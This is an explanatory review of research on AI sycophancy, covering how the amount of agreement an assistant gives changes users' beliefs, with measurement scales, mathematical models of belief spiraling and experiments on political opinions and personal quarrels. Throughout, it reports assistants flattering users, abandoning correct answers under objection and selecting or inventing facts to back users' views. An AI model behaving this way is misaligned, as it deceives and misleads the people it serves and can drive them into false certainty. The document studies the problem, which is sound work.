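# How the amount of agreement from an AI assistant changes what users believe

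## What counts as a dose of agreement and what counts as a change of belief

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini tend to side with the user. They endorse opinions the user has just stated, praise drafts the user has shared, and sometimes drop a correct answer because the user objected. Researchers use the term sycophancy for agreement or praise that an assistant gives because it matches the user's view, whether or not the view deserves it. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update of its GPT-4o model after acknowledging that the model behaved this way. The usual explanation is that developers train models according to which answers people prefer, and people often prefer to hear that they are right.

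The dictionary defines a sycophant as someone who flatters powerful people for gain. AI researchers mostly leave out motive, which nobody can observe, and use the word more broadly. In *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) reviewed 70 papers and found the word used for giving in to the user on facts, slanting the evidence, praising the user's intelligence and soothing the user's feelings. They also surveyed 106 experts, 94% of whom called sycophancy a significant problem in current systems. But when the experts rated 24 concrete behaviours, one expert's ratings poorly predicted another's (a reliability of 0.18, where 1 would mean perfect agreement).

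People worry about how agreeable AI assistants affect users, and several experiments suggest that talking to one can leave people more certain of their views, or more extreme in them. How that effect grows with the amount of agreement is a separate question. Pharmacologists would answer it with a dose-response curve, which relates the size of a dose to the size of its effect. Drawing one here requires a scale for the dose, which is the amount of agreement, and a scale for the response, which is the change in belief.

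### Agreement with a user who is right

*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes genuine from sycophantic agreement by comparing the user's claim *c*, the model's answer *y* and the true answer *y\**. The model agrees whenever *y* = *c*. If the user believes that 18 − 12 = 6 and the model agrees, the agreement is genuine. If the user believes that 18 − 12 = 5 and the model agrees, the agreement is sycophantic, provided the model gets the answer right when nobody has suggested one. This condition excludes cases where the model agrees because it doesn't know the right answer.

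Genuine and sycophantic agreement can read identically, although they differ inside the model. In one model that Vennemeyer and colleagues examined, the activation patterns behind them were almost the same in the early layers and almost unrelated by layer 25. But users see only the text, and a user who cannot check the claim has no reason to gain less confidence from a false "yes" than from a true one.

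Many questions people bring to an assistant have no *y\**. On these questions, it is reasonable for the assistant to move somewhat towards the user's view, because an opinion is evidence. A doctor who suspects pneumonia has probably noticed something, and an assistant should raise its estimate when she says so. *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) separates this reasonable movement from sycophancy by asking a model for a probability three times: with no opinion in the prompt, with the opinion of an unnamed third party, and with the same opinion attributed to the user. Suppose the answers are 60%, 68% and 85%. The third party's opinion raised the estimate by 8 points, and attributing it to the user raised it by a further 17, which count as sycophancy. The method is imperfect, since a user may well know more about her own case than an unnamed stranger does, but it defines sycophancy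 without an answer key.

The agreement rate is the share of a user's stated views or claims that an assistant endorses. It does not by itself measure sycophancy. If 80% of users' claims are correct, a perfectly accurate assistant agrees with 80% of them.

### Scales for the dose

The agreement rate is still the most natural scale for a dose of agreement. On test questions with two possible answers, where the prompt includes the user's own view, a model that ignored that view would match it about half the time, so 50% is neutral. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, used such questions to check that four assistants given different instructions differed in how often they agreed. Agreement is harder to score in advice. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, use an action endorsement rate, which is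 the percentage of approving replies among those that explicitly approve or disapprove of what the user did. Human advisers, their point of comparison, approved in 39% of cases on general advice questions. The median model gave an explicit verdict on only 885 of 3,027 such questions. A reply that offers helpful next steps without judging the user's conduct isn't counted, though Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that it may work as tacit approval.

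The supporting share is the percentage of the considerations an assistant raises that favour the user's initial leaning. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) computed it for about 10,000 conversations. It captures some of the agreement that the endorsement rate misses. For example, an assistant that gives four reasons for the user's leaning and one against has a supporting share of 80%, even if it never writes "I agree".

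Most experimenters set the dose with a written instruction telling the assistant to be supportive, be very supportive, or challenge the user. This method is easy and ranks the doses, but it doesn't show how far apart they are. Naveed and Fain's "soft" and "hard" sycophants both validated users 94% of the time, but the hard one accepted the user's framing of a situation 13 percentage points more often. Whether "hard" is a much larger dose than "soft" depends on which of those behaviours changes users' beliefs.

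A finer control reaches inside the model. Researchers collect its internal activations on examples that show a behaviour and on examples that do not, and subtract one average from the other. The difference, *w*, is a steering vector. Adding it to the activations *h* while the model is writing,

*h′* = *h* + *αw*,

strengthens the behaviour when *α* is positive and weakens it when *α* is negative. The number *α* works like a dial, and Vennemeyer and colleagues found that the behaviour they targeted shifted steadily in one direction as they turned it. But a setting of 2 need not produce twice the agreement of a setting of 1, and it has no fixed meaning from one model to the next.

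Scores on these scales can't be converted into one another. Ye and colleagues cite two published tests that rank the same models in opposite orders. Gemini is the most sycophantic model tested on SycEval, which counts how often a model gives in to factual objections, and the least sycophantic on ELEPHANT, which counts how often a model validates users or accepts their framing when giving advice.

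### Asking people how sycophantic a chatbot is

The remaining option is to ask people to rate the chatbot. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026) built a questionnaire for conversations that have no right answer. They wrote 30 statements from dictionary definitions and earlier papers, and 291 people each read an exchange between a user and a chatbot and rated how well the statements described the chatbot. A second sample of 291 rated new conversations on 16 statements. Factor analysis, which groups statements that people tend to answer alike, left eight of them in three groups. A third sample of 295 supported this grouping. The three-factor model fitted clearly better than a single-factor model, though one of its fit indices fell just outside the customary limit.

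The three facets are Uncritical Agreement (the chatbot supported the user's viewpoint and did not dispute the user's points or assumptions), Obsequiousness (it flattered too much and seemed eager to please) and Excitement (it was enthusiastic about the conversation and the user). As a test of the scale, participants in the second and third samples read conversations with a chatbot that had been instructed either to agree with and flatter the user or to challenge the user. Their average ratings, from 1 to 5, were as follows:

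| | Second sample, high-sycophancy chatbot | Second sample, low-sycophancy chatbot | Third sample, high-sycophancy chatbot | Third sample, low-sycophancy chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole scale | 4.09 | 2.70 | 3.94 | 2.92 |
| Uncritical Agreement | 4.46 | 2.70 | 4.20 | 3.01 |
| Obsequiousness | 3.82 | 2.17 | 3.64 | 2.37 |
| Excitement | 3.93 | 3.51 | 4.01 | 3.61 |

The two chatbots differed by a very large amount on the whole scale, 2.3 standard deviations in the second sample and about 1.6 in the third. They differed by only about half a standard deviation on Excitement. Excitement was also associated with higher trust in the chatbot, while Obsequiousness was associated with lower trust, so a total score combines things that users like with things that put them off.

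The scale has some gaps as a measure of dose. None of its eight statements covers whether the user was right, so warranted agreement scores as high as unwarranted agreement. Rehani and colleagues tested it on two chatbots with very different scores, so it is unclear how well it separates chatbots that are more alike. Scores also depend on the rater. When GPT-4 rated the full pool of 838 conversations on the same statements, the two chatbots scored 4.91 and 2.62, a gap of 2.3 points, compared with 1.4 in the second human sample. The human raters were also judging conversations they had not taken part in. Users may notice less in their own conversations, since it is easy to mistake agreement with one's own opinion for good sense.

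### Scales for the response

"Belief change" covers at least four things. Attitude extremity is how far a stated opinion lies from the neutral point of the scale. Certainty is how sure a person says they are. Direction is whether the opinion moved towards or away from a given position. Choice is what the person then does, preferably with something at stake. Some studies measure willingness to act rather than choice. Cheng and colleagues, for example, asked people how right they had been in a quarrel and how willing they were to make amends.

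An invented example shows how different measures of belief change can give different results. A town is considering closing its high street to cars. Residents rate the plan from 1 to 7, with 4 as neutral, say how sure they are, and may donate part of £10 to the campaign for closure. Nadia starts at 5, is 60% sure, and would give £3. After talking to an assistant, she is still at 5 and still gives £3, but is now 85% sure. Tom starts at 3, is 70% sure, and would give nothing. After his conversation, he is at 5, is only 50% sure, and still gives nothing. Tom has changed sides, but his view is no more extreme, because 3 and 5 are both one point from neutral. An experimenter who recorded only extremity would therefore find no change in either resident. Recording certainty would show a rise for Nadia and a fall for Tom. Comparing their ratings would show convergence, because the gap between them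 closed from two points to zero (a widening gap is divergence).

In two studies, assistants affected people's confidence differently from their choices or opinions. Conlon and Schwardmann found that an ordinary assistant brought the choices of people with opposite leanings closer together but made them more confident that they had chosen well. Naveed and Fain found that people changed their opinion ratings about as often in discussions with an accuracy-first assistant as with an unmodified one (36% and 38% of discussions), but their confidence fell more often with the accuracy-first one (14% against 4%).

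### Five curves, and why two points cannot choose between them

On the two-option test questions, the dose *d* runs from 0, for a neutral assistant that agrees with the user half the time, to 1, for one that always agrees. *E* is the resulting change in a measure of belief, such as extremity.

If the effect is linear, each extra unit of agreement adds the same amount, so *E* = *bd*. If there is a threshold *t*, the effect is zero when *d* ≤ *t* and *E* = *b*(*d* − *t*) above it. A saturating effect rises quickly and then flattens, as in *E* = *md*/(*d* + *k*), where *m* is the ceiling and *k* is the dose that produces half of it. An inverted U rises and then falls, which might happen if users trusted moderate agreement but began to discount an assistant that agreed with everything. The effect could also be zero at every dose. "Threshold" can also mean the dose at which the effect changes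 direction. For example, an assistant that mostly objects might make users less sure and one that mostly agrees might make them surer, with the effect crossing zero at some dose in between.

Suppose an experiment finds that opinions become 0.40 points more extreme with an assistant that agrees 90% of the time (*d* = 0.8) than with a neutral one. Four of the five curves fit that result exactly.

| Shape | One formula that fits | Change at 70% agreement | Change at 90% agreement |
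|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.5*d* | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Threshold | 2(*d* − 0.6) above *d* = 0.6, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Saturating | 0.45*d*/(*d* + 0.1) | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| Inverted U | 2.5*d*(1 − *d*) | 0.60 | 0.40 |

The curves differ only at middle levels of agreement, which is where ordinary products fall. The unmodified assistant that Naveed and Fain tested agreed with users on 72% to 80% of such questions. If a developer cut agreement from 90% to 70%, the effect would disappear under the threshold curve, barely change under the saturating curve, and grow under the inverted U.

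A null result from two doses doesn't establish the shape of the relationship either. The inverted U in the table gives 0.40 at both 60% and 90% agreement, so an experimenter who tested only those two doses would see no difference and might conclude that agreement does not matter. Two doses below a threshold, or two on a plateau, would also show no difference.

A study with three levels of agreement, such as "neutral", "soft" and "hard", can show whether the effect keeps rising as agreement increases. It can show whether the rise is slowing down only if someone has also measured how much each assistant agrees with users. Without that measurement, the distances between the levels are unknown, and the same results can form a straight line or a curve depending on where "soft" is placed on the axis.

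### Where zero is

Many experiments include a group that talks to no assistant, but this group should not be treated as receiving a zero dose of agreement. A conversation provides facts, arguments and arithmetic along with agreement, so the difference between a chat and no chat combines the effects of the information and the agreement. In the experiment by Conlon and Schwardmann, the ordinary assistant was sycophantic, but people who used it still answered questions with a correct answer more accurately, by 0.12 standard deviations. It also narrowed the gap between people with opposite leanings. A version instructed to be more sycophantic left the gap about the same as with no chat. If "no chat" is plotted as a dose of zero, the gap appears to shrink and then grow again as the dose rises, an artefact of giving the first group neither the agreement nor the information.

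A better baseline for zero agreement is an assistant that talks just as much but takes no side. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) used an assistant that presented several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing, and gave it the same instructions on tone and style as their sycophantic assistant. This is still not quite a pure baseline, because several perspectives give users more information than one. In two of their studies, they also tested an assistant that challenged the user, and kept it as a separate condition because a challenge may have effects of its own. If an experiment compares only an agreeing assistant with a challenging one, a difference between the groups could mean that agreement made people's views more extreme, that challenge made them more moderate, or some of each.

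## What mathematical models predict about the shape of the curve

Each of the five curves follows from some set of assumptions about how people treat a reply that agrees with them. Several groups of researchers have written such assumptions as equations. Their models show what would have to be true of users for the effect to rise steadily, start suddenly, level off or reverse, but not which curve is right.

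### A simulated conversation

Some people come out of long chatbot conversations certain of outlandish things. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) asked whether this could happen even to someone who reasons perfectly. Their simulated user tries to answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether vaccines are dangerous. In every run, the true answer is that vaccines are safe. The user starts out 50% confident in each answer, and the conversation lasts 100 rounds of four steps each.

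1. The user voices a view, which she picks at random in proportion to her current belief. If she is 70% sure that vaccines are dangerous, she says so in about 70% of rounds.
2. The bot privately draws two facts, which could be news headlines. Since vaccines are safe, each fact has a 3/5 chance of being reassuring and a 2/5 chance of being alarming. If they were dangerous, the two chances would swap.
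3. The bot reports one fact. With probability 1 − *π* it is impartial, which means that it picks one of the two at random and reports it truthfully. With probability *π* it is sycophantic and reports whatever best supports the view she has just voiced, even if it has to make the fact up.
4. The user updates her belief by Bayes' rule.

By Bayes' rule, each alarming fact multiplies the user's odds that vaccines are dangerous by 1.5, because such a fact is 1.5 times as likely if vaccines are dangerous as if they are safe (3/5 against 2/5). Each reassuring fact divides the odds by 1.5. One alarming fact takes her from 50% to 60%, and a second takes her to 69%. Once she has heard 12 more alarming facts than reassuring ones, the odds are about 130 to 1 (1.5¹²), or just over 99%. Chandra and colleagues count a conversation as catastrophic if she ever reaches 99% confidence in the false view. They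 ran 10,000 conversations at each value of *π* from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.1.

They also varied the user and the bot. A naive user takes every reply to be impartial. An informed user knows that the bot may be sycophantic, starts with no idea how often, and estimates *π* as she goes along. A factual bot may choose which true fact to report but may not invent one. The four combinations gave these curves for the rate of false certainty, compared with a bot that is always impartial:

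| | Bot that may invent facts | Factual bot |
|---|---|---|
| Naive user | Rises from nearly zero to 50%, and is already above the impartial rate at *π* = 0.1 | Lower, but still rises with *π* and is above the impartial rate at 0.1 |
| Informed user | Above the impartial rate from 0.1 to 0.5, then declines from about 0.6 | Rises with *π* and is above the impartial rate from 0.2 |

The sycophantic bot caused more false certainty in naive users, at every *π* above zero, than a bot that invented facts at random regardless of what the user said. So falsehood alone does not explain the effect. The sycophantic bot does more damage because the user's belief affects what she says, and the bot's replies depend on what she says.

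The scale for *π* is close to the dose scale *d* in the previous section. An impartial reply supports an undecided user's view half the time, so an inventing bot agrees with her in 50% + 50% × *π* of rounds, which makes *π* equal to *d*. Chandra and colleagues estimate that current models have a *π* of roughly 0.5 to 0.7. But they took that figure from SycEval, which tests whether models give in to objections, so it is only a loose guide to where real products fall on these curves.

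### A threshold in the drift but not in the outcome

The following calculation uses the paper's settings but is not in the paper. Suppose a naive user voices the false view in every round. An inventing bot then sends her an alarming fact with probability *π* + 0.4(1 − *π*). When *π* is above 1/6, this probability exceeds one half and her belief drifts towards the falsehood. When *π* is below 1/6, her belief drifts towards the truth despite the flattery. A factual bot can send an alarming fact only if it has drawn one, and with two facts the chance of that is 1 − (3/5)² = 0.64. The probability of an alarming message is therefore 0.64*π* + 0.4(1 − *π*), so her belief drifts towards the falsehood only when *π* is above about 0.42.

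Both thresholds correspond to the same agreement rate. The drift reverses when the bot supports the false view more than half the time, because this user gives equal weight to a fact on either side. The factual bot needs a higher *π* to reach that rate because it often has no suitable fact to report. This protection depends heavily on how many facts the bot has, which Chandra and colleagues set at two for convenience. With five facts, a factual bot reverses the drift at a *π* of 0.19, and with ten at 0.17, almost the same as a bot that invents facts freely. An assistant that can quote from the whole internet has far more than ten facts available.

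The rate of false certainty rises smoothly with *π* instead of jumping at 1/6, because the simulated user does not always voice the false view. While she is undecided, she voices the true view half the time, and then the bot's flattery pushes her towards the truth. If *q* is her belief in the false view, an inventing bot sends an alarming fact with probability *πq* + 0.4(1 − *π*), which exceeds one half only when *q* is greater than 0.4 + 0.1/*π*. A user who stays below this tipping point will probably recover, but if a run of alarming facts carries her past it, she will probably get worse. As *π* rises, the tipping point falls towards 50%, so a shorter run of alarming facts is enough to carry her past it.

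The table gives the tipping point at several values of *π*. The last column, calculated from the same settings, gives the share of naive users who would reach 99% confidence in the false view if the conversation had no time limit. Stopping at 100 rounds makes the shares somewhat smaller.

| *π* | Belief in the false view beyond which it tends to grow | Share who ever become 99% sure of it |
|---|---|---|
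| 0 | none | 1% |
| 0.1 | none | 3% |
| 0.2 | 90% | 9% |
| 0.3 | 73% | 17% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 31% |
| 0.8 | 53% | 44% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |

The resulting curve, which counts every simulated user who was ever badly wrong, is a shallow S. It is steepest when *π* is between about 0.1 and 0.5 and has no threshold at 1/6. A threshold does appear there if the researcher counts only those of the same users who stayed wrong. When *π* is below 1/6, every user who becomes falsely certain eventually recovers, provided she keeps talking, but above 1/6 some never recover.

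### When agreement makes users suspicious

An informed user gives less weight to replies that agree with her. Suppose she knows that an inventing bot is sycophantic half the time. If she voices the false view and hears an alarming fact, the fact multiplies the odds by only 0.8/0.7, or about 1.14, because it might be flattery. She would need 35 such messages, not 12, to go from 50% to 99%. A reassuring fact can't be flattery, so it keeps its full weight of 1.5. If *π* is 1, she learns nothing from agreement and her belief doesn't change. The curve is an inverted U because she trusts some replies that she shouldn't from a moderately sycophantic bot, but can tell when a bot is extremely sycophantic and discounts its agreement.

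The hump is very low, though. A Bayesian who starts at even odds, with a correct model of where her evidence comes from, reaches odds of 99 to 1 in favour of a falsehood in at most one conversation in 99. Here that limit applies to the average over all values of *π*, so the informed user's rate averages about 1% at most, while the naive user's rate climbs to 50%. Chandra and colleagues make the fair point that even small increases matter when a billion people use a product, but in this model most of the danger comes from not knowing about sycophancy.

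The curve for a factual bot does not turn down in the same way, and at high *π* a factual bot misleads informed users more often than one that invents facts. Chandra and colleagues suspect that selective truth is harder to detect. A factual bot sometimes has to disagree with the user because both of its facts go against the user's view, and this makes it look less sycophantic than it is.

All of this requires people to lose trust in an assistant that keeps agreeing with them. Chandra and colleagues cite studies in which some people who noticed a chatbot's sycophancy became sceptical, while others accepted or even welcomed it. Trust can also rise for good reason, because a source that shares a well-founded view is more likely to be accurate. Cheng and Reshidi (2026), in *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification*, review economic models built on this idea, including one in which people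 judge a source by whether it matches their own reasoning. If that reasoning is even slightly biased, they come to trust like-minded sources too much. *The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust* (2019) describes simulated groups of 50 people who judge sources in a similar way. Updating trust stabilised the disagreement between groups with opposed beliefs, because a person who thinks a source is wrong more often than right can count its objections as support. If trust rises this way, each agreeing reply adds weight to the next, and the curve would bend upwards instead of downwards as it does for the informed user.

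How users check answers also matters. In Cheng and Reshidi's model, a company wants its assistant to look as reliable on every topic as it is on the advertised ones. If users check every answer equally often, the company does best by having the assistant exaggerate, which moves answers away from what users already believe. If users check surprising answers sufficiently more often, some of the answers that are best for the company lean towards the user's view, because those are checked less. The users least likely to examine agreement then receive more of it. Assigning the amount of agreement at random in an experiment breaks this link, but in everyday use, people who receive more agreement may well be less willing to question it.

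### Certainty without progress

In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) model a similar user but a milder kind of sycophancy. The user has seen initial data *d*₀ and holds beliefs *p*(*h* | *d*₀) about the possible explanations *h*. She picks one explanation, *h*\*, with probability proportional to her belief in it, and tells the chatbot. An unbiased chatbot ignores her choice and shows her an example of how the world really works. A sycophantic chatbot shows her an example drawn from *p*(*d* | *h*\*), which is what she would see if *h*\* were true. She treats either example as independent evidence.

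With the unbiased chatbot, each example *dᵢ* adds log *p*(*dᵢ* | *h*) to the logarithm of her belief in explanation *h*. After many examples, the total is largest for the explanation that best fits the real process, so she ends up certain of the truth if it is among the explanations she is considering.

With the sycophantic chatbot, average over the explanations she might have picked and the example she might have received. The chance of her seeing a particular example *d*₁ is

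Σ *p*(*d*₁ | *h*\*) *p*(*h*\* | *d*₀), summed over *h*\*.

The denominator in Bayes' rule, which is how likely she herself thought that example was, is the same sum. The two cancel, leaving

*E*(*p*(*h* | *d*₀, *d*₁)) = *p*(*h* | *d*₀).

On average, the user's belief is the same after the conversation as before it, because the chatbot has been showing her evidence that matches what she already expected.

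Individuals still become more certain, as an example with the likelihoods of 3/5 and 2/5 shows. A user who is 60% sure that vaccines are dangerous voices that view 60% of the time, so she sees an alarming fact with probability 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. An alarming fact raises her belief to 69%, and a reassuring one lowers it to 50%. Her average belief after one round is 0.52 × 69.2% + 0.48 × 50% = 60%, which is where she started. But over many rounds, users' beliefs spread out towards 0% and 100%. In the long run, 60% of users who start with her belief become certain that vaccines are dangerous and 40% become certain that they are safe, whichever is true.

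This implies that, in an experiment, average belief should not move but certainty should rise. A researcher who compared only group averages would report no effect, even if everyone had become certain of their beliefs. Batista and Griffiths tested the contrast between confidence and discovery in a number-rule game.

Their derivation compares full sycophancy with none, so it reveals little about the shape of the curve in between. The model is easy to extend by making a share *π* of the replies sycophantic. With the same likelihoods, a user who always voices the false view then drifts towards it once *π* exceeds 0.5. This threshold differs from the earlier two, 1/6 and 0.42, but all three mark the point above which the chatbot supports a false view more than half the time. If these models are roughly right, experimenters should report how often the assistant supported people who were wrong,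 since the same share of "sycophantic" replies corresponds to a different rate of such support for each kind of bot.

### Users who expect to be flattered

In a theoretical appendix to the study described earlier, Conlon and Schwardmann let users correct for sycophancy before they respond to it. Two users each want to choose an action as close as possible to an unknown number *θ*, and one user's initial estimate is higher than the other's by Δ*μ*. The assistant receives a noisy signal *s* of *θ* and trades off agreeing with the user against reporting the signal accurately. Its best compromise is to send *s* + *β* to the user with the higher estimate and *s* − *β* to the other, where the slant *β* measures its sycophancy.

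Users don't know *β* exactly, but they know from experience that assistants have an average slant of *β̄*. Each user subtracts that amount from the advice and then averages the result with her own estimate, giving the advice a weight *w* between 0 and 1. The gap between the two users changes by

*w*(2(*β* − *β̄*) − Δ*μ*).

The −Δ*μ* term moves the two users' beliefs closer together, because both users are now updating on the same signal. The other term moves their beliefs further apart, but only to the extent that the assistant is more sycophantic than they expected.

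Suppose the estimates start at 2 and −2, *w* is 0.5 and the expected slant is 1. If the assistant's actual slant is also 1, the gap between the estimates shrinks from 4 to 2. At a slant of 2 it shrinks to 3, at a slant of 3 it stays at 4, and at a slant of 4 it grows to 5. The change in the gap rises in a straight line with the slant, so sycophancy has an effect at any dose. In this example, advice brings people together when the slant is below 3 and drives them apart when it is above 3. This threshold is higher for people who began further apart.

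If every assistant moved to a slant of 4 and users came to expect it, the gap would shrink to 2 again. A sudden increase in agreement should therefore move people along the line, but if the increase is permanent, the effect should disappear once they adjust. People who underestimate the usual slant converge less. Conlon and Schwardmann connect this to their finding that less frequent AI users converged less, although another possible explanation is that frequent users are better at getting useful information out of a chatbot.

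Correcting for an assistant's slant is demanding because users must know the average slant and recognise which part of a conversation it affected. The slant must also be something they can subtract. If an assistant leaves out the one fact that would have changed a user's mind, the user can't recover that fact by discounting what the assistant did say.

The equations also imply that any conversation should make a user surer by the same amount, however sycophantic the assistant was, though the appendix does not discuss this. In the model, a user's remaining uncertainty depends on how noisy the advice usually is, not on what the assistant said. The data only partly fit this prediction, because the more sycophantic version in the experiment left people surer than the ordinary one on tasks without a correct answer. People may correct for an assistant's slant better in what they choose than in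 how confident they feel.

### What it takes to get a sharp threshold

Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026), in *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap*, borrow their mathematics from physics. They track a user's belief as log-odds *H*, with zero meaning undecided. When neither view has a natural advantage, belief changes at the rate

d*H*/d*t* = *aH* − 2*r* sinh *H*.

The first term is the echo, which grows as the user becomes more convinced. The second is her drift back towards doubt, which grows much faster than the echo when *H* is large. If *a* is below 2*r*, she returns to being undecided wherever she starts. If *a* is above 2*r*, being undecided is unstable, and even the slightest lean grows into one of two settled convictions. For *r* = 0.5, the threshold is *a* = 1. The calculated settled belief is 50% up to that point, then 68% at *a* = 1.1, 84% at 1.5 and 90% at 2, so the curve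 has a true threshold and saturates above it.

The sharpness comes from two opposing forces in the model, a push that grows with conviction and a pull back towards doubt. Real people may not behave this way. Ghosh and colleagues chose values of *r* and *a* to illustrate the mathematics and did not estimate them from data on people.

Even if the models that predict a threshold are right, experiments might never show one. The feedback *a* is the product of how strongly the assistant echoes the user and how much the user likes flattery. Someone who likes flattery half as much reaches the threshold at twice as much echoing, and someone indifferent to flattery never reaches it. If thresholds vary widely within a group, the average response rises gradually even though individual responses jump. To see the jumps, a researcher would have to test the same people at several levels of echoing.

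In the Bayesian models, nothing moves the user towards doubt, and a message heard in round 3 counts just as much in round 100. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence against this. The researchers collected 390,447 messages from 19 people who had all had relatively severe delusional episodes while using chatbots, and used a language model to mark each message that endorsed a delusional idea. They then estimated how much each such message raised the odds of another one, and how quickly that influence faded. The chatbot's influence on the person had a half-life of 0.81 turns.

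If evidence faded that fast for the user in Chandra and colleagues' model, even constant agreement would not make her certain. Each alarming fact would multiply her odds by 1.5 when it arrived, but only about 42% of its effect (in log-odds) would remain at the next turn. Her odds would level off at about 2 to 1, a probability of 67%. With less agreement, the average effect would be proportional to the excess of agreeing over disagreeing messages, so the curve would be a straight line with a low maximum.

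This probably overstates how quickly agreement wears off. Mehta and colleagues measured what people wrote, which may differ from what they believed. A person's own delusional messages also made further ones more likely, with a half-life of 2.4 turns, so an idea could outlast the reply that encouraged it. Chatbots also tended to repeat themselves, and the influence of their earlier messages on their later ones was the strongest overall. The Bayesian models leave this out, because their bot reacts only to the latest thing the user said. The study was not an experiment, and half-lives estimated from such severe cases may not hold for ordinary users. Still, they make it hard to assume that evidence has a permanent effect.

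### Data that would tell the models apart

The models differ in their predictions about the shape of the curve and about other things. The other predictions help distinguish the models, because several of them can produce similar curves when the amount of agreement varies over a narrow range.

| What users do | Curve it produces | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Take replies at face value and remember them (Chandra and colleagues, naive user) | Smooth S for false certainty | Agreeing replies lose force as a conversation goes on |
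| Grow suspicious of agreement (Chandra and colleagues, informed user with an inventing bot) | Low inverted U | Trust rises with the agreement rate |
| Subtract the slant they expect (Conlon and Schwardmann) | Straight line that crosses zero, flat once expectations adjust | Telling people about the slant makes no difference |
| Respond to an echo that grows with their conviction, against a pull towards doubt (Ghosh and colleagues) | Threshold, then saturation | No individual jumps as the dose rises |
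| Forget each reply quickly (half-life from Mehta and colleagues) | Straight line with a low ceiling | The change is as large a week later |

Varying what users expect is the cleanest way to test whether they correct for an assistant's slant or take its replies at face value. A researcher could give people assistants with several measured rates of agreement and, at each rate, truthfully tell some of them how often their assistant sides with users and tell the others nothing. If people correct for slant, the warning should remove most of the effect at every rate. The warning should also reduce the effect if people take replies at face value only because they don't know about the slant, so the two accounts differ mainly in what they predict without a warning. In that case, experienced users should show little effect at familiar rates of agreement if Conlon and Schwardmann are right, and a large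 effect if most people are naive.

Researchers could ask people for their belief after every reply to see whether the tenth agreement changes it as much as the first, and ask again some days later to see whether the effect lasts. They should publish the spread of final beliefs as well as the average, because Batista and Griffiths's model predicts that the average will stay the same while individual beliefs cluster at both extremes.

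Experiments need to include some low rates of agreement. In the Bayesian examples, the drift reverses when an assistant supports a wrong user half the time, so an experiment that compares 70% with 90% agreement would miss the reversal. The inverted U would be harder to detect at any rate of agreement if its peak is as low as the informed user's curve suggests. An experimenter would need about 3,600 people in each group to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a rise in false certainty from 0.8% to 1.5%.

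## Experiments that compare an agreeing assistant with another assistant or with none

Researchers have tested whether agreement changes beliefs by giving some people an assistant that agrees with them, giving others something else, and comparing the groups afterwards. The experiments have covered political opinions, personal quarrels and a number puzzle. Each time, people whose assistant took their side ended up surer of themselves than people whose assistant opposed them. The apparent size of the effect depends a great deal on what the comparison groups received, which ranged from a chat about pets to an assistant that told people they had behaved badly.

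### Political opinions

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reported three experiments with 3,285 people. In the first, 1,083 Americans rated how much they agreed with gun control and how certain they were, talked briefly with GPT-4o, and then gave both ratings again. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) describes the four versions of the conversation. A sycophantic chatbot was told to validate and affirm the person's view, a disagreeable one was told to question it and suggest other perspectives, and an unprompted one had no special instructions. The control group talked to a chatbot about owning dogs and cats instead of guns.

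*What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) reports that, compared with the control group, the sycophantic chatbot made attitudes 2.68 percentage points more extreme and the disagreeable one made them 2.28 points less extreme. Certainty rose by 4.04 points with the sycophantic chatbot. The unprompted chatbot did not significantly increase extremity, although Rathje and colleagues had predicted that it would. These shifts are modest, but they came from a single short conversation about a subject on which most Americans have already heard many arguments.

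A second experiment, with 1,019 people and GPT-5, extended the test to abortion, immigration and universal healthcare. Sycophantic chatbots also made people more inclined to think they were better than average on traits such as intelligence and empathy. This could be a response to direct flattery more than to agreement. Batista and Griffiths modelled one of their own assistants on this design and told it to make people feel intelligent as well as correct.

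The third experiment (1,183 people, with GPT-5, Claude and Gemini) separated two things that a sycophantic chatbot usually does together, telling users they are right and giving them facts that support their side. Rathje and colleagues dropped the unprompted chatbot and made two versions each of the sycophantic and disagreeable chatbots, one that provided facts and one that only validated or disagreed. When the chatbots provided facts, people who talked to the sycophantic one ended up with more extreme views than people who talked to the disagreeable one. Without facts, this difference disappeared. Validation instead affected how much people enjoyed talking to the chatbot.

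If this is right, the supporting share measures the dose better than the agreement rate does, at least in politics. A chatbot that compliments the user and then lays out both sides would give a low dose. The evidence is only suggestive, though. The claim about facts requires the difference between one pair of chatbots to be larger than the difference between the other pair, and finding that only one of those differences is significant doesn't establish this.

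Participants tended to see the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased. This is some evidence against the idea that people discount agreement because they suspect flattery, since a suspicious user should trust the disagreeable chatbot more. But people may resent being contradicted and still trust an assistant that agrees with everything less than one that agrees with most things, which this experiment could not test.

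### Imagined and real quarrels

Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments on quarrels, with 2,405 participants in total. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people ask strangers whether they have behaved badly. The researchers chose posts where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong but GPT-4o had not. Some participants read GPT-4o's own reply, which took the poster's side. Others read a version that GPT-4o had rewritten, in the same style, to follow the argument of the human comment that found the poster at fault. Participants then wrote a message to the other person in the dispute. They also rated from 1 to 7 how right they had been and how much they agreed that they should apologise, do something to make things better, and change something about themselves.

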